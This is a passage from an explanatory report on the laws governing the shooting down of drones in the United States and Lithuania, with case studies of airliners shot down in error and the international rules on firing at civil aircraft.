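The two incidents pushed the FAA and the Pentagon to test a laser together and agree on its use, which they had failed to do before. They ran the test on 7 and 8 March at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. SOFX (2026) identifies the laser as the 20-kilowatt Army Multi-Purpose High Energy Laser (AMP-HEL). On 10 April, the FAA and the Pentagon signed an agreement that allows its use along the southern border. The FAA (2026) announced that the assessment had confirmed "proper safety controls" and found no undue risk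 to passenger aircraft.

This addresses the danger that closed El Paso's airspace, but not the mistakes about targets. A laser can be safe for airliners even if its crew can't tell a smuggler's drone from a balloon or a CBP patrol.

The military began reporting successes in the summer, and on 27 August it announced that AMP-HEL had shot down three Mexican cartel drones in the Rio Grande Valley in southern Texas. *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border* (Stone, 2026) reports that the military described the drones as a physical threat to American personnel. The military did not give the exact location or make clear whether the drones were over the United States or Mexico. Stone's report also does not explain how the crew knew that they were cartel drones. The crew may have had excellent evidence, such as a camera picture of a package or a track that began across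 the river, but the public has only the military's word for it, and the official version of the El Paso incident had also begun with a cartel drone.

By early September, 11 drones had been shot down in less than two weeks. Military officials told CBS News (2026) that the number of drones probing the border had fallen by 75% over the same period. At the 2024 rate, about 2,000 drones would have appeared along the whole border in two weeks, so the loss of 11 could not account for the drop. If the shootings caused it, they must have done so mostly by leading smugglers to stop flying or go elsewhere. Two weeks is too short to tell which happened, or to rule out an ordinary lull.

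Altman (2026), in *Laser Weapons Will Be Deployed At Cape Canaveral Spaceport*, reports plans to extend the use of lasers beyond the border to protect the Florida launch site from drones. In November 2026, five federal departments signed a memorandum setting up a common process for evaluating counter-drone technology and deploying it without interfering with aircraft or navigation equipment. The memorandum builds on the laser assessment and on a temporary flight restriction along the southern border, according to Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026).

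In one respect, hostile drones will be harder to identify at Cape Canaveral than at the Rio Grande. Rocket launches attract thousands of spectators, and some will probably let their drones stray into the closed area while trying to get a better view, so a drone over the launch site is weaker evidence of a hostile purpose. These pilots will still be breaking the rules, and a crew may have good reason to stop any drone near a fuelled rocket.

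## Drone shoot-down laws in Lithuania and the United States

In late 2025, Lithuania and the United States both widened the legal authority to shoot down drones. Lithuania relaxed the conditions under which soldiers may fire at a drone, and the US Congress extended counter-drone powers, previously limited to federal agencies, to local police and prison staff. The Pentagon also gave its base commanders more freedom to act against drones.

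### Lithuania's new test

In July 2025, two drones of a model that Russia uses against Ukraine flew into Lithuania from Belarus, one of them carrying explosives. On 23 September, the Lithuanian parliament, the Seimas, amended the Aviation Law and the Statute on the Use of Military Force under an urgent procedure. AFP's *Lithuania eases rules on shooting down drones* (2025) quotes the defence minister, Dovilė Šakalienė, who wanted "a mechanism that allows us to react instantly". Every member present voted for the amendments, and the new power they gave her took effect on 1 October.

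Journalists described Lithuania's old test for using force against drones in three ways. Ukrinform's *Lithuanian Seimas approves amendments allowing army to shoot down drones* reports that soldiers could use force only against aircraft used as weapons in prohibited areas. Skėrytė's *Lithuania’s MoD seeks more power to use military force against drones* (2025) reports that the aircraft had to pose a real threat to facilities of national importance. RBC-Ukraine's *Lithuania allows military to shoot down drones violating airspace* (2025) reports that a drone had to be either armed or an immediate threat to such facilities. In each version, someone had to judge what the drone could do or was about to do.

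The new test is mainly about rules. Under Article 10 of the Statute, the defence minister or a person authorised by the minister may order force against a drone if two conditions hold:

1. The drone is in a prohibited or restricted zone.
2. It is not following the procedure that the commander of the armed forces has set for flights there.

The drone doesn't have to be armed or heading for anything important, and nobody has to find out who is flying it.

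The minister's power to delegate is important because there may be very little time to act. Vilnius is about 30 kilometres from Belarus, so a drone flying at 200 km/h could reach the capital nine minutes after crossing the border.

Article 10 applies only in restricted airspace zones, so RBC-Ukraine's report that the army may now shoot down any drone entering the country is overstated. The zones can still cover a large area. In October 2025 the transport minister created a grid of 26 across the country, according to LRT's *Lithuania designates 26 restricted airspace zones to strengthen security* (2025). The amendments include a mechanism for activating zones, so where the law applies on a given day depends partly on which zones are active.

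The Lithuanian government's draft amendment to its statute on the use of military force, dated 2 June 2026 (*Lietuvos Respublikos karinės jėgos naudojimo statuto 1, 2, 8, 10 straipsnių pakeitimo*), would let soldiers use force against drones that break flight rules or threaten the security of the defence institutions' work. Government lawyers questioned the wording of the second ground in a table of comments on the draft (*Derinimo pažyma*). The defence ministry replied in an explanatory note (*Aiškinamasis raštas*) that technology changes too fast for a law to list every threat in advance, and that the rules of engagement will supply the detail.

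The draft would also extend both articles to "other autonomously or remotely controlled objects" in the air. The ministry mentions the army's work against balloons that smugglers send from Belarus, but the new wording might not cover them, because a balloon drifting on the wind isn't obviously under anyone's control.

### How close this comes to an identification rule

Article 10 lets the commander decide what a drone must do, and doesn't itself require an identity signal or a matching flight. If the commander's procedure requires only advance permission, a drone that has permission complies even if it broadcasts no signal. But the procedure could also require drones to broadcast Remote ID, which would make any silent drone non-compliant. The commander can therefore create something very close to an identification rule without further approval from parliament.

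Unlike such a rule, it permits a shot but does not require one. The defence ministry said soldiers would use force only "in cases of absolute military necessity" and would take all possible precautions to protect people and property. The Statute's general principles of necessity and proportionality also apply. A wedding photographer who flies a drone into an active zone by mistake meets both conditions in Article 10, but a person should then decide that there is no need to shoot it down. Programming a gun with only the two conditions would leave out that decision.

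Crewed aircraft have more protection than drones. The drone clause doesn't apply to them, and civil crews need special permission to enter a restricted zone. Permit rules published by the Lithuanian Seimas require applicants to describe their route, aircraft, radio and transponder. The air force commander or a deputy decides whether to grant the permit, so the air force has a list of flights to expect. The 2025 amendments also require pilots to use radio and transponders in uncontrolled airspace, where air traffic controllers don't direct flights. That should make it easier to distinguish a light aircraft from a propeller-driven attack drone.

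A pilot whose transponder and radio have both failed is less safe. Another clause of Article 10 covers any aircraft used as a weapon, whether or not anyone is aboard, and its present wording seems to require only that somebody is "possibly" using it that way. A silent light aircraft heading for the centre of Vilnius might meet that standard. The June draft would require established facts showing that the aircraft is being used as a weapon to harm people or property, which is considerably better protection. (International law also restricts firing at civil aircraft.)

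### Drones that strayed from Ukraine

Over the Baltic states in 2026, NATO jets shot down drones that had strayed from Ukraine. The drones were non-compliant and dangerous, but no enemy had sent them. Two incursions in one week in May set off air-raid alerts in Lithuania. LRT's *Lithuania ready to shoot down aircraft violating airspace, says president* (2026) reports that President Gitanas Nausėda was ready to shoot down any aircraft that violated the country's airspace, even with expensive missiles, because "human lives are priceless". Taken literally, "any aircraft" goes further than Article 10 allows.

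These cases are the strongest argument for Lithuania's new test. A stray drone isn't attacking anything in Lithuania, so under the old test an officer might have had to establish that it was armed or about to hit an important building. But it could still kill someone on the ground when it comes down. Under the new test, the minister can order a shot without first establishing whose drone it is or what its operator intended.

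For stray drones, the share of non-compliant aircraft that are dangerous, whoever sent them, is a more useful base rate than the share that are hostile. A Ukrainian drone over Lithuania is friendly, so shooting it down is a false positive by the usual definition, even though it may well be the right decision if the drone carries explosives and is approaching a town.

That share will vary greatly by place and time. Most non-compliant drones may be dangerous near the Belarusian border on a night when the army has activated a zone and few hobbyists are flying, but almost none will be over Vilnius on a summer afternoon. The army can keep the share high by activating zones only when it has reason to expect intruders, although some hobbyists won't hear about the closure in time.

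Even when the drone is dangerous, firing may not be the safest choice. The defence ministry points out that a house in Poland was damaged in September 2025 when forces there acted against a Russian drone. If a stray drone is over forest and about to run out of fuel, letting it crash could be safer than firing a missile at it. The necessity test takes this into account, but the two conditions in Article 10 don't.

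### What American police and prison agencies may do

The SAFER SKIES Act became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defence act. Jamming or destroying a drone can break federal laws against aircraft sabotage, computer hacking and interference with communications. Since 2018, Congress had exempted the justice and homeland security departments from these laws when they acted against threatening drones. Before the act, local officers could take part only as deputies on an FBI task force.

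The Act extends the exemption to state, local, tribal and territorial police and correctional agencies until the end of 2031. DroneXL (2025), a news site for drone owners, titled its summary "Local Cops Can Now Take Down Your Drone". More than 30 governors had asked Congress for clearer powers, according to the National Governors Association's *Governors Applaud Congressional Action on Drone Threats*.

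They can do so only after meeting a long list of conditions, which the two departments set out in an interim rule that took effect on 1 July 2026. The rule appears in the Department of Homeland Security's *6 CFR Part 124*:

- **Training.** An officer may detect drones with restricted equipment and warn their operators after an online course, which takes about an hour according to HSToday's *New Federal Counter-Drone Rule Gives Local Police and Corrections Agencies Authority* (2026). To jam, take over or destroy a drone, an officer needs a drone pilot's certificate and a residential course at an FBI centre in Alabama. The full course lasts two weeks, and there is a shorter one for prison staff.
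- **Equipment.** Agencies may use only approved categories of technology, and only approved products once the government has listed some in that category. Equipment that transmits also needs authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).
- **Airspace.** An agency normally notifies the federal government 30 days before an operation and coordinates with the FAA. Once it activates a jammer or weapon, it has five minutes to tell air traffic control, or longer if that isn't practicable.
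- **Emergencies.** Qualified officers may act without advance coordination if a drone poses an imminent risk to human life, but must complete the notifications within two hours.

These conditions work much better for protecting a football match or a prison than for responding to a drone that appears unexpectedly over a town. A prison can get a standing plan for up to a year, but a patrol officer who sees a suspicious drone will usually have to call someone else.

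Few agencies can use the power yet. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026), the FBI centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies by 1 July. Most of those agencies therefore had only one qualified officer, who can't cover every shift. The departments expect about 150 agencies to have officers trained within two years.

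### The threat an officer must show

Before acting, an officer must determine that the drone is a "credible threat". A drone meets this test if a reasonable person with the officer's training and experience, knowing what the officer knew, would conclude that it poses a risk they can put into words. The rule lists signs including intelligence, an unusual payload, an approach towards something protected, and failure to respond to warnings. A history of intrusions at the same site isn't enough by itself, because something happening at the time must indicate that this particular drone is a current risk.

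The rule doesn't name Remote ID, but it lists flights that don't comply with FAA requirements among the signs of a threat. A missing Remote ID broadcast presumably counts if the drone was supposed to send one. A single sign can establish a threat if it is "sufficiently probative", so an officer could try to justify a shot by citing the missing broadcast alone.

In most places that would be a poor justification. In the earlier city example, only about 0.4% of the silent drones were hostile, even with good compliance. Presence in a closed zone can be equally weak evidence. ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026) reports that officials recorded more than 600 drone incursions into restricted airspace around American World Cup venues by 20 June, nine days after the tournament began. If one of those drones had been an attacker, destroying every intruder would have brought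 down about 600 others to stop it.

The U.S. Senate's *SAFER SKIES Act* (2025), a stand-alone version of the law, adds Remote ID to the ways agencies may warn a drone's operator.

The officer must also make reasonable efforts to confirm that the target isn't a known authorised aircraft. For busy airspace, the agency must appoint someone to track those aircraft, with a direct line to the officer at the controls. These requirements address the kind of mistake the military made in Texas when it shot down a border agency's drone, but they don't bind the military. A match with a known flight is a reason not to fire, but the lack of a match justifies firing only if the drone is also a credible threat.

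The table applies the two laws to four aircraft.

| Aircraft | Lithuania, in an active restricted zone | US police and prison agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Lost military drone that may carry explosives | Yes, if force is necessary | Yes, if force is proportionate |
| Hobbyist's drone hovering without permission | It meets both conditions in Article 10, but force must still be necessary | Only if the officer can explain what risk it poses now |
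| Delivery drone with permission and a broken Remote ID transmitter | Depends on the commander's procedure | Probably not, if the team knows about the flight |
| Light aircraft with a dead transponder | Only if it may be in use as a weapon | Never |

"Never" in the last row means that the rule gives agencies no legal power over any aircraft with people aboard. But an officer who mistakes distant lights for a drone will believe that the power applies.

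### A person for every shot

The interim rule has no section on automation, but it effectively requires a human in the loop. The qualified officer must personally carry out the command that affects the drone, not just supervise someone else doing it. Qualified staff must also judge the threat in real time before any such action, and a gun left in automatic mode would fire without that judgement.

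A jammer complicates this because it can affect every drone in range that uses the same frequencies, when the officer may have judged only one of them to be a threat. The rule partly addresses this by requiring the least disruptive method that will work and forbidding any action that creates a greater danger than the drone does.

It also protects an officer who decides not to fire. A supervisor of any rank may order the officer to hold fire, but may not order a shot that the officer thinks the rule forbids, and the agency may not punish an officer who refuses in good faith. Either person can therefore prevent the shot. This should reduce false positives but lead to some false negatives, when an officer is wrong to hold fire.

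### Commanders of military bases

Base commanders work under a separate, looser policy, which the Secretary of War signed on 8 December 2025. According to the Department of War's *JIATF-401 Announces Updated Guidance to Counter Drone Threats in the Homeland*, commanders are no longer limited to defending the area inside the fence. Unauthorised surveillance of a designated site now counts as a threat, and commanders may judge threats on the "totality of circumstances". Unlike the police rule, the policy allows trained contractors to operate counter-drone equipment.

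The Department of War's *Fact Sheet* says the department avoided "overly prescriptive engagement criteria" to give commanders as much flexibility as possible. Each base had 60 days to write its own procedures.

Brigadier General Matt Ross, who directs the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, said unauthorised flights were "a surveillance threat even before they breach an installation perimeter". A drone can indeed film a base from outside its perimeter. But many American drone flights need no individual permission, so it is unclear what makes a flight just outside a base unauthorised. A commander who took Ross's remark literally would treat non-compliance as proof of a threat. The policy doesn't require this, and a careful commander would also consider the drone's behaviour and try to find its pilot.

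### Objections and replies

Vertical Aviation International, which represents the helicopter industry, calls the interim rule a solid foundation but wants a more objective definition of "credible threat". Harrison (2026), writing for the group in *Counter-UAS and the ever-evolving low-altitude airspace*, says police forces could otherwise apply the term inconsistently and disrupt lawful flights. She expects this problem to grow as flights beyond the pilot's sight become routine, because a delivery drone miles from its operator may look suspicious to an officer who doesn't know about it.

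The association also worries about helicopters, which often fly below 400 feet, where most drones are. It wants police to notify helicopter dispatch centres as well as air traffic control. An air ambulance flying at 120 knots covers 10 nautical miles within the five-minute limit. Advance coordination with the FAA reduces the danger at planned events, but it may not have happened before an emergency.

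In Commercial UAV News' *The Rising Threat Landscape*, apparently written before the Act passed, a former director of aviation at the US Interior Department argues that American agencies were buying equipment without working out when to use it. He recalls families who brought a child's new drone to the National Mall in Washington without knowing the airspace was closed. He gives a similar example from 1983, when he was a Navy pilot off Lebanon. Controllers sent him towards an unidentified aircraft that was approaching his carrier and cleared him to arm his missiles. When he got close enough to look, he found a friendly Learjet that had strayed from its training area.

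He wants every aircraft, crewed or not, to broadcast its position, and Lithuania's transponder requirement is a step in that direction. Universal broadcasting would make a missing signal better evidence of a threat, but the Learjet would still have been where it wasn't supposed to be.

In response to complaints about vagueness, the departments say their definition adapts a standard that federal agencies have used since 2018, modelled on how courts judge a police officer's use of force. This is a fair defence of the legal wording, but it is less reassuring about accuracy, because an officer can act reasonably and still be wrong, particularly when almost every drone in the area is harmless. The departments skipped the usual consultation before the rule took effect, citing the World Cup and the country's 250th anniversary celebrations, and accepted comments until 4 September.

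CTIA, the mobile phone industry's association, has challenged the FCC's part in the scheme. It argues that a ruling by FCC staff conflicts with the commission's interpretation of jamming, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026).

Civil liberties concerns are mostly about surveillance, because detecting a drone can involve intercepting its signals, including video. Autonomy Global's *Will Trump EO on Counter-UAS Unleash Constitutional Wrath?* raises constitutional questions about a 2025 executive order that directs the FAA to give police automatic, real-time access to the personal information linked to Remote ID signals. The interim rule limits interception and generally requires intercepted control signals to be deleted within 180 days. It also forbids officers to count constitutionally protected activity, such as filming a protest, as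 evidence of a threat. But another clause bans using the powers "solely" to interfere with such activity, which could allow an agency to interfere if it also gives a safety reason.

### When a lawful drone is destroyed

In Lithuania, people harmed when the military lawfully shoots down a drone may have to bear the cost themselves. The Civil Code provides compensation for damage from unlawful acts, but for damage from lawful acts only where a specific law requires it. The defence ministry acknowledges that no such law covers military force. If soldiers correctly shoot down an attack drone and the wreckage falls through someone's roof, the owner can in theory sue whoever sent the drone but has little chance of collecting.

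The June 2026 draft, which set 1 August as its starting date, would make the state pay for direct losses in such cases. Victims would have three years to claim, and the state could spread large payments over ten years. Lithuania would also pay for damage from lawful shots by other NATO forces on its territory. It could recover 75% of the cost from the country that sent the forces under NATO's existing agreement on visiting forces, but it would waive that right to make it easier for allies to operate there.

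The draft is less clear about the drone's owner. It excludes anyone whose own actions created the threat soldiers were responding to, which sensibly rules out an attacker. If the drone was being flown within the rules, shooting it down was probably unlawful and its owner could already claim under the Civil Code. A hobbyist who strayed into a restricted zone is in a worse position, because the shot may have been lawful and the state could argue that the hobbyist caused the threat. The state could then also try to recover from the hobbyist what it paid for damage to a neighbour's roof. On paper, the draft might even give Lithuania a claim against Ukraine over a stray drone from there.

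The American interim rule provides no compensation and creates no right to sue over violations. The Act also lets agencies that follow the rule operate despite state law, which could defeat an ordinary property damage claim. An owner could still argue that destroying the drone was an unreasonable seizure under the Fourth Amendment, which the rule leaves in force, but a court might well accept that the officer made a reasonable mistake.

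Within the agency, much of the responsibility falls on the officer who acted, because nobody could have ordered that officer to fire against their own judgement. The penalties are mostly for failing to coordinate. An agency that knowingly skips federal coordination risks a fine of up to $100,000, which doesn't apply if it coordinates as required but destroys a harmless drone through poor judgement, though it could then lose its accreditation. An agency that interferes with a lawful drone must immediately notify the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. The FBI must then inform other affected agencies, but the rule doesn't require anyone to tell the drone's owner.

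## Airliners shot down in error and the law on firing at civil aircraft

Drone laws assume that nobody is aboard the target, but air-defence crews have killed hundreds of airline passengers while aiming at what they took for a military aircraft or a missile. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The Airbus was climbing along its normal route, as the ship's Aegis system correctly recorded, and its transponder was sending a civil code. The captain decided to fire after his crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, wrongly linked a military code to the airliner, failed to find the flight in an airline timetable, and reported that it was descending towards them like an attacking fighter.

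### Flight 752 and the misaligned launcher

On 8 January 2020 Iran's Revolutionary Guard shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, a Boeing 737 that had just taken off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired about 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that American and allied forces were using. The Guard expected the United States to strike back, so it placed mobile missile launchers around the capital. The launcher that fired on the airliner was a Russian-made Tor-M1 (also called the SA-15).

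Iran's civil accident board published its final report in March 2021. The Government of Canada published *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) three months later. Its investigators used classified intelligence but had no access to the launcher, its crew or its recorders. The two reports broadly agree on the sequence below, except for the rows marked as Iran's claims. Times are local.

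| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About midnight | The launcher arrives west of Tehran |
| About 2.00 | Iran fires its missiles at the bases in Iraq |
| 4.54 | The crew move the launcher 100 metres, which leaves it misaligned, and put it on standby (Iran's claim) |
| 5.00 to 5.39 | Four other airliners take off |
| 5.55 | Flight 752 receives clearance to start its engines, after a request to the military |
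| 6.07 | The crew take the launcher off standby (Iran's claim) |
| 6.12 | Flight 752 takes off |
| 6.13:56 | The operator starts to analyse the track and classifies it as a threat |
| 6.14:19 | He tries to report it to a coordination centre, which receives nothing (Iran's claim) |
| 6.14:39 | He fires the first missile |
| 6.14:56 | The missile explodes near the airliner |
| 6.15:09 | He fires a second missile |
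| 6.18:23 | The airliner crashes |

The launcher's screen shows directions correctly only if the crew have aligned the system with north. Iran's final report puts the misalignment at 105 degrees. (Binnie, in *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner*, gives 107, the figure in an earlier Iranian report.) An aircraft south-east of the launcher, at a bearing of 135 degrees, would have appeared at 240 degrees, towards the south-west. The airport was to the south-east and Iraq to the south-west, so an airliner leaving Tehran appeared to be arriving from Iraq, and the operator took it for a cruise missile.

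Rotating the picture changes a target's apparent direction, but missile experts told the Government of Canada's team that the error should not have affected its apparent speed or vertical movement. The airliner should therefore still have appeared to be climbing, which is odd behaviour for an incoming cruise missile. It is unclear how precisely this launcher displayed height. The experts also suggested that, if the operator had been assigned one sector to watch, he may have fixated on whatever appeared in it.

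### Forty-three seconds

According to Iran, the operator fired 43 seconds after he began to analyse the track and got no answer from the coordination centre in the last 20 of those seconds. The Canadian team could not confirm that he ever tried to contact it. Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guard's aerospace force, said the operator had 10 seconds to decide and "made the wrong decision".

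The procedure for a broken link should have protected the airliner. OPSGROUP, an association of flight operators, quotes an Iranian report from July 2020, which states that operators who can't reach the centre and have received no order to fire "are not authorised to fire". The Canadian investigators found nothing to contradict Iran's statement that the operator broke this rule. He also could have stopped after the first missile exploded, but fired again 13 seconds later. The launcher steers its missiles by radio, and experts thought he could probably have prevented a hit by cutting the guidance while a missile was in flight.

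Suppose a cruise missile would have killed 30 people, an invented figure. Counting only lives, as in the earlier comparison of a drone with a two-seat jet, he would have been justified in firing only if the chance that the target was a missile, rather than an airliner carrying 176 people, exceeded 176 / (176 + 30), or about 85%. A different figure could change this threshold considerably, but firing on a track near a working international airport would require very strong evidence under any plausible assumption.

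Twenty-one airliners had landed at Tehran's Imam Khomeini airport that morning and nine had taken off before flight 752, and no American attack came. The operator couldn't know that, and according to Hajizadeh, the air-defence network had warned its units several times of incoming cruise missiles. The operator therefore had reason to believe that any given target was far more likely to be a missile than it was.

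### A transponder that the launcher may not have been able to read

Flight 752's transponder was working, and air traffic control received its replies until the first missile exploded. But military experts told the Government of Canada's team that Russian identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment transmits its queries on a different radio band from the one that civil transponders answer. The team could not establish whether this launcher had such equipment or whether it was switched on. If the launcher was using it, no airliner in the area would have replied, so the lack of a reply could not have helped the operator distinguish an airliner from a hostile aircraft.

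The flight's identity had also reached the armed forces through a civil-military centre. Iran's report says the centre handled the request for clearance 18 minutes before take-off and received the civil radar data. Nobody outside Iran knows whether anyone sent that information on to the man at the launcher who was deciding whether to fire.

Two simpler checks might have helped. The Tor has a television camera, which could have shown the airliner's flashing lights in the dark, though surrounding lights might have obscured them. Some countries with older missile systems draw the civil air routes on the radar display and confirm them with headquarters. Flight 752 would have appeared well away from any such route because the display was 105 degrees out, and this would have made it look more suspicious. But the other airliners would have appeared off the routes too, and a crew who saw several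 of them there should have begun to doubt the display.

### What the two reports dispute

The main dispute is over how much to blame the operator. Iran's board treated his errors as the immediate cause and did not investigate the wider conduct of the armed forces. But *Mistaken Identity* (Werfelman, 2021) quotes the board's conclusion that ineffective risk management "failed to protect the flight safety". The Canadian investigators also blame his superiors. They think a headquarters that was exchanging target directions with the launcher should have noticed a 105-degree error during the six hours the launcher was probably in use.

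That argument depends on whether the launcher was on. After the crew moved it, four airliners took off on similar paths, and FlightGlobal has pointed out that little explains why the operator singled out the fifth. Iran says the launcher was on standby. If its radar was off until 6.07, flight 752 was the first departure the operator saw on the misaligned display, and nobody had an earlier chance to spot the error. The Government of Canada's team finds it hard to believe that a unit on the highest alert would have had its radar off, and also doubts that moving the launcher 100 metres would upset its alignment.

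If the team is right, the operator probably saw the earlier airliners coming from the wrong direction as well, and headquarters presumably told him each time not to fire. Flight 752 would then have been the first for which the call didn't get through. If the link did fail, the team thinks overload is a likelier cause than jamming. Only the launcher's recorders could settle this, and Iran has not released them.

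The reports also differ about the airspace. Iran's armed forces rated the risk of misidentifying an airliner leaving Tehran as "low", kept the airport open and did not warn airlines. Their only precaution for these flights was military clearance before take-off. The American aviation authority had barred US airlines from Iranian airspace at 3.40 that morning, citing "miscalculation or misidentification", but its notice didn't go to Ukraine. The Canadian team says the decision to keep the airspace over Tehran open was flawed, and lists it among several causes. Stopping departures for a few hours would have protected flight 752 whatever the operator believed.

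### Flight 8243 near Grozny

On 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines Embraer 190 from Baku was damaged as it tried to land in Grozny, the capital of Chechnya in southern Russia, while Russian forces there were defending against Ukrainian drones. The pilots flew it across the Caspian Sea with failing controls, and it crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan. According to The Astana Times' *AZAL Plane Crash Investigation Near Aktau Enters Final Stage*, 38 of the 67 people aboard died.

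Moscow at first blamed the Azerbaijan Airlines crash on a bird strike (Global Voices, *‘Foreign metal objects’ led to the crash of Azerbaijan Airlines flight*, 2025). Kazakhstan's preliminary report in February 2025 pointed to foreign metal objects instead. The Azerbaijani transport ministry read the report as showing that the aircraft had been in full working order and that there was no evidence of a collision with birds (Kun.uz, *Azerbaijan responds to Kazakhstan’s report on the AZAL plane crash*, 2025). In an interim report in December 2025, Kazakhstan attributed the damage "presumably" to "the impact of warhead elements", but said it was impossible to establish where the warhead came from (OC Media, *Kazakhstan’s interim report finds ‘warhead elements’ caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash*).

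In October 2025 President Vladimir Putin told his Azerbaijani counterpart, Ilham Aliyev, that two Russian air-defence missiles had exploded about ten metres from the Azerbaijani airliner. He blamed the presence of Ukrainian drones and technical failures in the Russian system, and promised compensation. In February 2026 Azerbaijan's foreign minister was still asking for the payment and for a legal assessment, and on 1 May Kazakhstan said its investigation was still open (Caucasian Knot's *Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport has not closed its investigation* (2026)).

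"Technical failures" could mean that software classified the airliner as a drone, that a missile aimed at a drone went astray, or that a link to air traffic control was down. Putin did not say in his statement which of these happened or whether a person approved the launch, and the published findings do not include those details. Flight 8243 is therefore good evidence that defending against drones near a working airport can kill passengers, but it reveals little about automatic fire.

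The airliner was on a scheduled flight and its pilots were talking to controllers at Grozny, so the controllers knew what it was. But Flightradar24, which collects aircraft's position broadcasts, said that strong jamming of satellite navigation had caused the airliner to transmit bad position data. Such jamming is a common defence against drones. An air-defence crew who compared the broadcast with their radar would have found no aircraft at the broadcast position and an unexplained object somewhere else. If the jamming was Russian, the defenders had made one of their own means of recognising airliners unreliable.

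Neither a transponder's reply to radar nor a telephone call to the control tower depends on satellite navigation, but the public record doesn't show whether the missile crew had access to either. As at Tehran, closing the airspace in time would have made both unnecessary, and Aliyev complained that Russia should have closed it before anyone fired.

### The Korean airliner and Article 3 bis

The treaty rule against shooting at airliners was a response to an earlier misidentification. On 1 September 1983 Korean Air Lines flight 007, a Boeing 747 flying from Alaska to Seoul, strayed hundreds of kilometres off course into Soviet airspace. Soviet commanders assumed it was an American reconnaissance plane, and on their orders a fighter shot it down, killing all 269 people aboard. The fighter pilot had reported that the target wasn't responding to IFF, but no Korean airliner could have responded,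 because none carried Soviet codes.

In May 1984, a special assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, adopted Article 3 *bis* as an amendment to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that has governed international civil aviation since the 1940s. The article took effect in 1998, once enough countries had ratified it. Under its first paragraph, every state "must refrain from resorting to the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight", and a state that intercepts one must not endanger the people aboard.

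The article also confirms that a state may order an aircraft to land if it is flying over the state's territory without permission, or if there are reasonable grounds to think it is being used for purposes the Convention doesn't allow. The aircraft must obey, but the article does not make disobedience, let alone silence, a ground for shooting. A rule that permits firing on any unidentified aircraft therefore conflicts with the article whenever the aircraft is a civil one.

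The prohibition has one reservation, which preserves states' rights and duties under the United Nations Charter. The Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, so a state could argue that it may shoot down an airliner that attackers are about to fly into a city. Lawyers disagree about how far this argument extends. The Charter's right of self-defence concerns relations between states, and it is much less clear whether it helps justify a government firing on one of its own airliners, hijacked by its own citizens, over its own territory.

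Cases of mistaken self-defence are even harder to judge. The United States maintained that the Vincennes had fired at flight 655 in self-defence. In a 1996 settlement, it paid $61.8 million for the victims' families without accepting legal liability. Iran has called the destruction of flight 752 a human error. Canada, Britain, Sweden and Ukraine complained to ICAO's council under Article 3 *bis* in 2024. The council rejected Iran's objection to its jurisdiction in March 2025, and Iran appealed to the International Court of Justice.

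One ruling now bears on mistakes. In May 2025 the same council found that Russia had broken the article when a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. A Dutch criminal court had earlier accepted that the missile's crew probably believed they were firing at a military aircraft. Together, the two decisions suggest that an honest mistake doesn't excuse the state. Russia has appealed the council's decision.

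### What an interceptor does before anyone fires

ICAO's *Rules of the Air*, an annex to the Convention, sets out how a military aircraft should deal with a civil one that nobody can identify. In outline:

1. **Ask first.** The military tries to identify the aircraft through air traffic control. Interception is a last resort.
2. **Approach.** The interceptor comes up from behind and takes a position to the left of the aircraft, slightly above and ahead of it, where the pilot can see it. At first it stays at least 300 metres away, then moves in slowly, no closer than it needs to.
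3. **Signal.** The interceptor rocks its wings and flashes its lights, which means "you have been intercepted, follow me". The other pilot does the same and follows.
4. **Call.** The interceptor tries the emergency frequency, 121.5 megahertz, using a short list of standard words in case the pilots share no language.
5. **Escort.** The interceptor leads the aircraft to a suitable airport, circles it and lowers its wheels to show that the pilot should land. If the aircraft proves harmless, the interceptor breaks away in a sharp climbing turn, and the pilot may go on.

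The interception procedure does not include shooting. A defence that fired solely because of a missing signal would abandon the procedure after its first step, even though the wing signals are meant for this situation. They need no electricity, so they still work if the other aircraft's radio and transponder have both failed.

Pilots who fly alongside an aircraft can also see things that no radio signal would reveal. In August 2005 a Helios Airways Boeing 737 that had lost cabin pressure stopped answering the radio and circled near Athens. The pilots of two Greek F-16s flew alongside and saw an empty captain's seat, a motionless co-pilot and oxygen masks hanging in the cabin. They could not save the 121 people aboard, but they had learned that the airliner was not attacking anyone.

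Interception procedures protect an aircraft only if the interceptor's crew and their commanders follow them. The Soviet pilot who shot down a Korean airliner in 1983 flew close enough to see its flashing lights, but he never called on the emergency frequency, and the cannon rounds he fired as a warning contained no tracer, so the Korean crew probably didn't see them. In April 2001 a Peruvian fighter, working with a CIA surveillance aircraft looking for drug smugglers, shot down a floatplane carrying American missionaries, killing a woman and her baby daughter. The floatplane's pilot had been in contact with a control tower, and nobody had used the plane's registration number to identify its owner. The CIA's inspector general later found that crews in the anti-smuggling programme had routinely disregarded the required steps.

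The procedure also needs time and an aircraft to carry it out. Fighters on alert usually take several minutes to get into the air, and flight 752 had been flying for about three when the first missile exploded. The operator of a ground launcher can't look into the cockpit or signal to the crew by rocking his wings, as a fighter pilot can. If he can't reach headquarters either, he has only the radar track and perhaps a camera, which is a good reason for the rule that he should hold his fire.

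Small drones fit the procedure badly because they have nobody aboard to see the signals. The nearest equivalent is to find the operator or send up another drone for a closer look. The closer look is still worthwhile because it would show whether the supposed drone is actually an aircraft with people aboard.

### Whether the article protects drones

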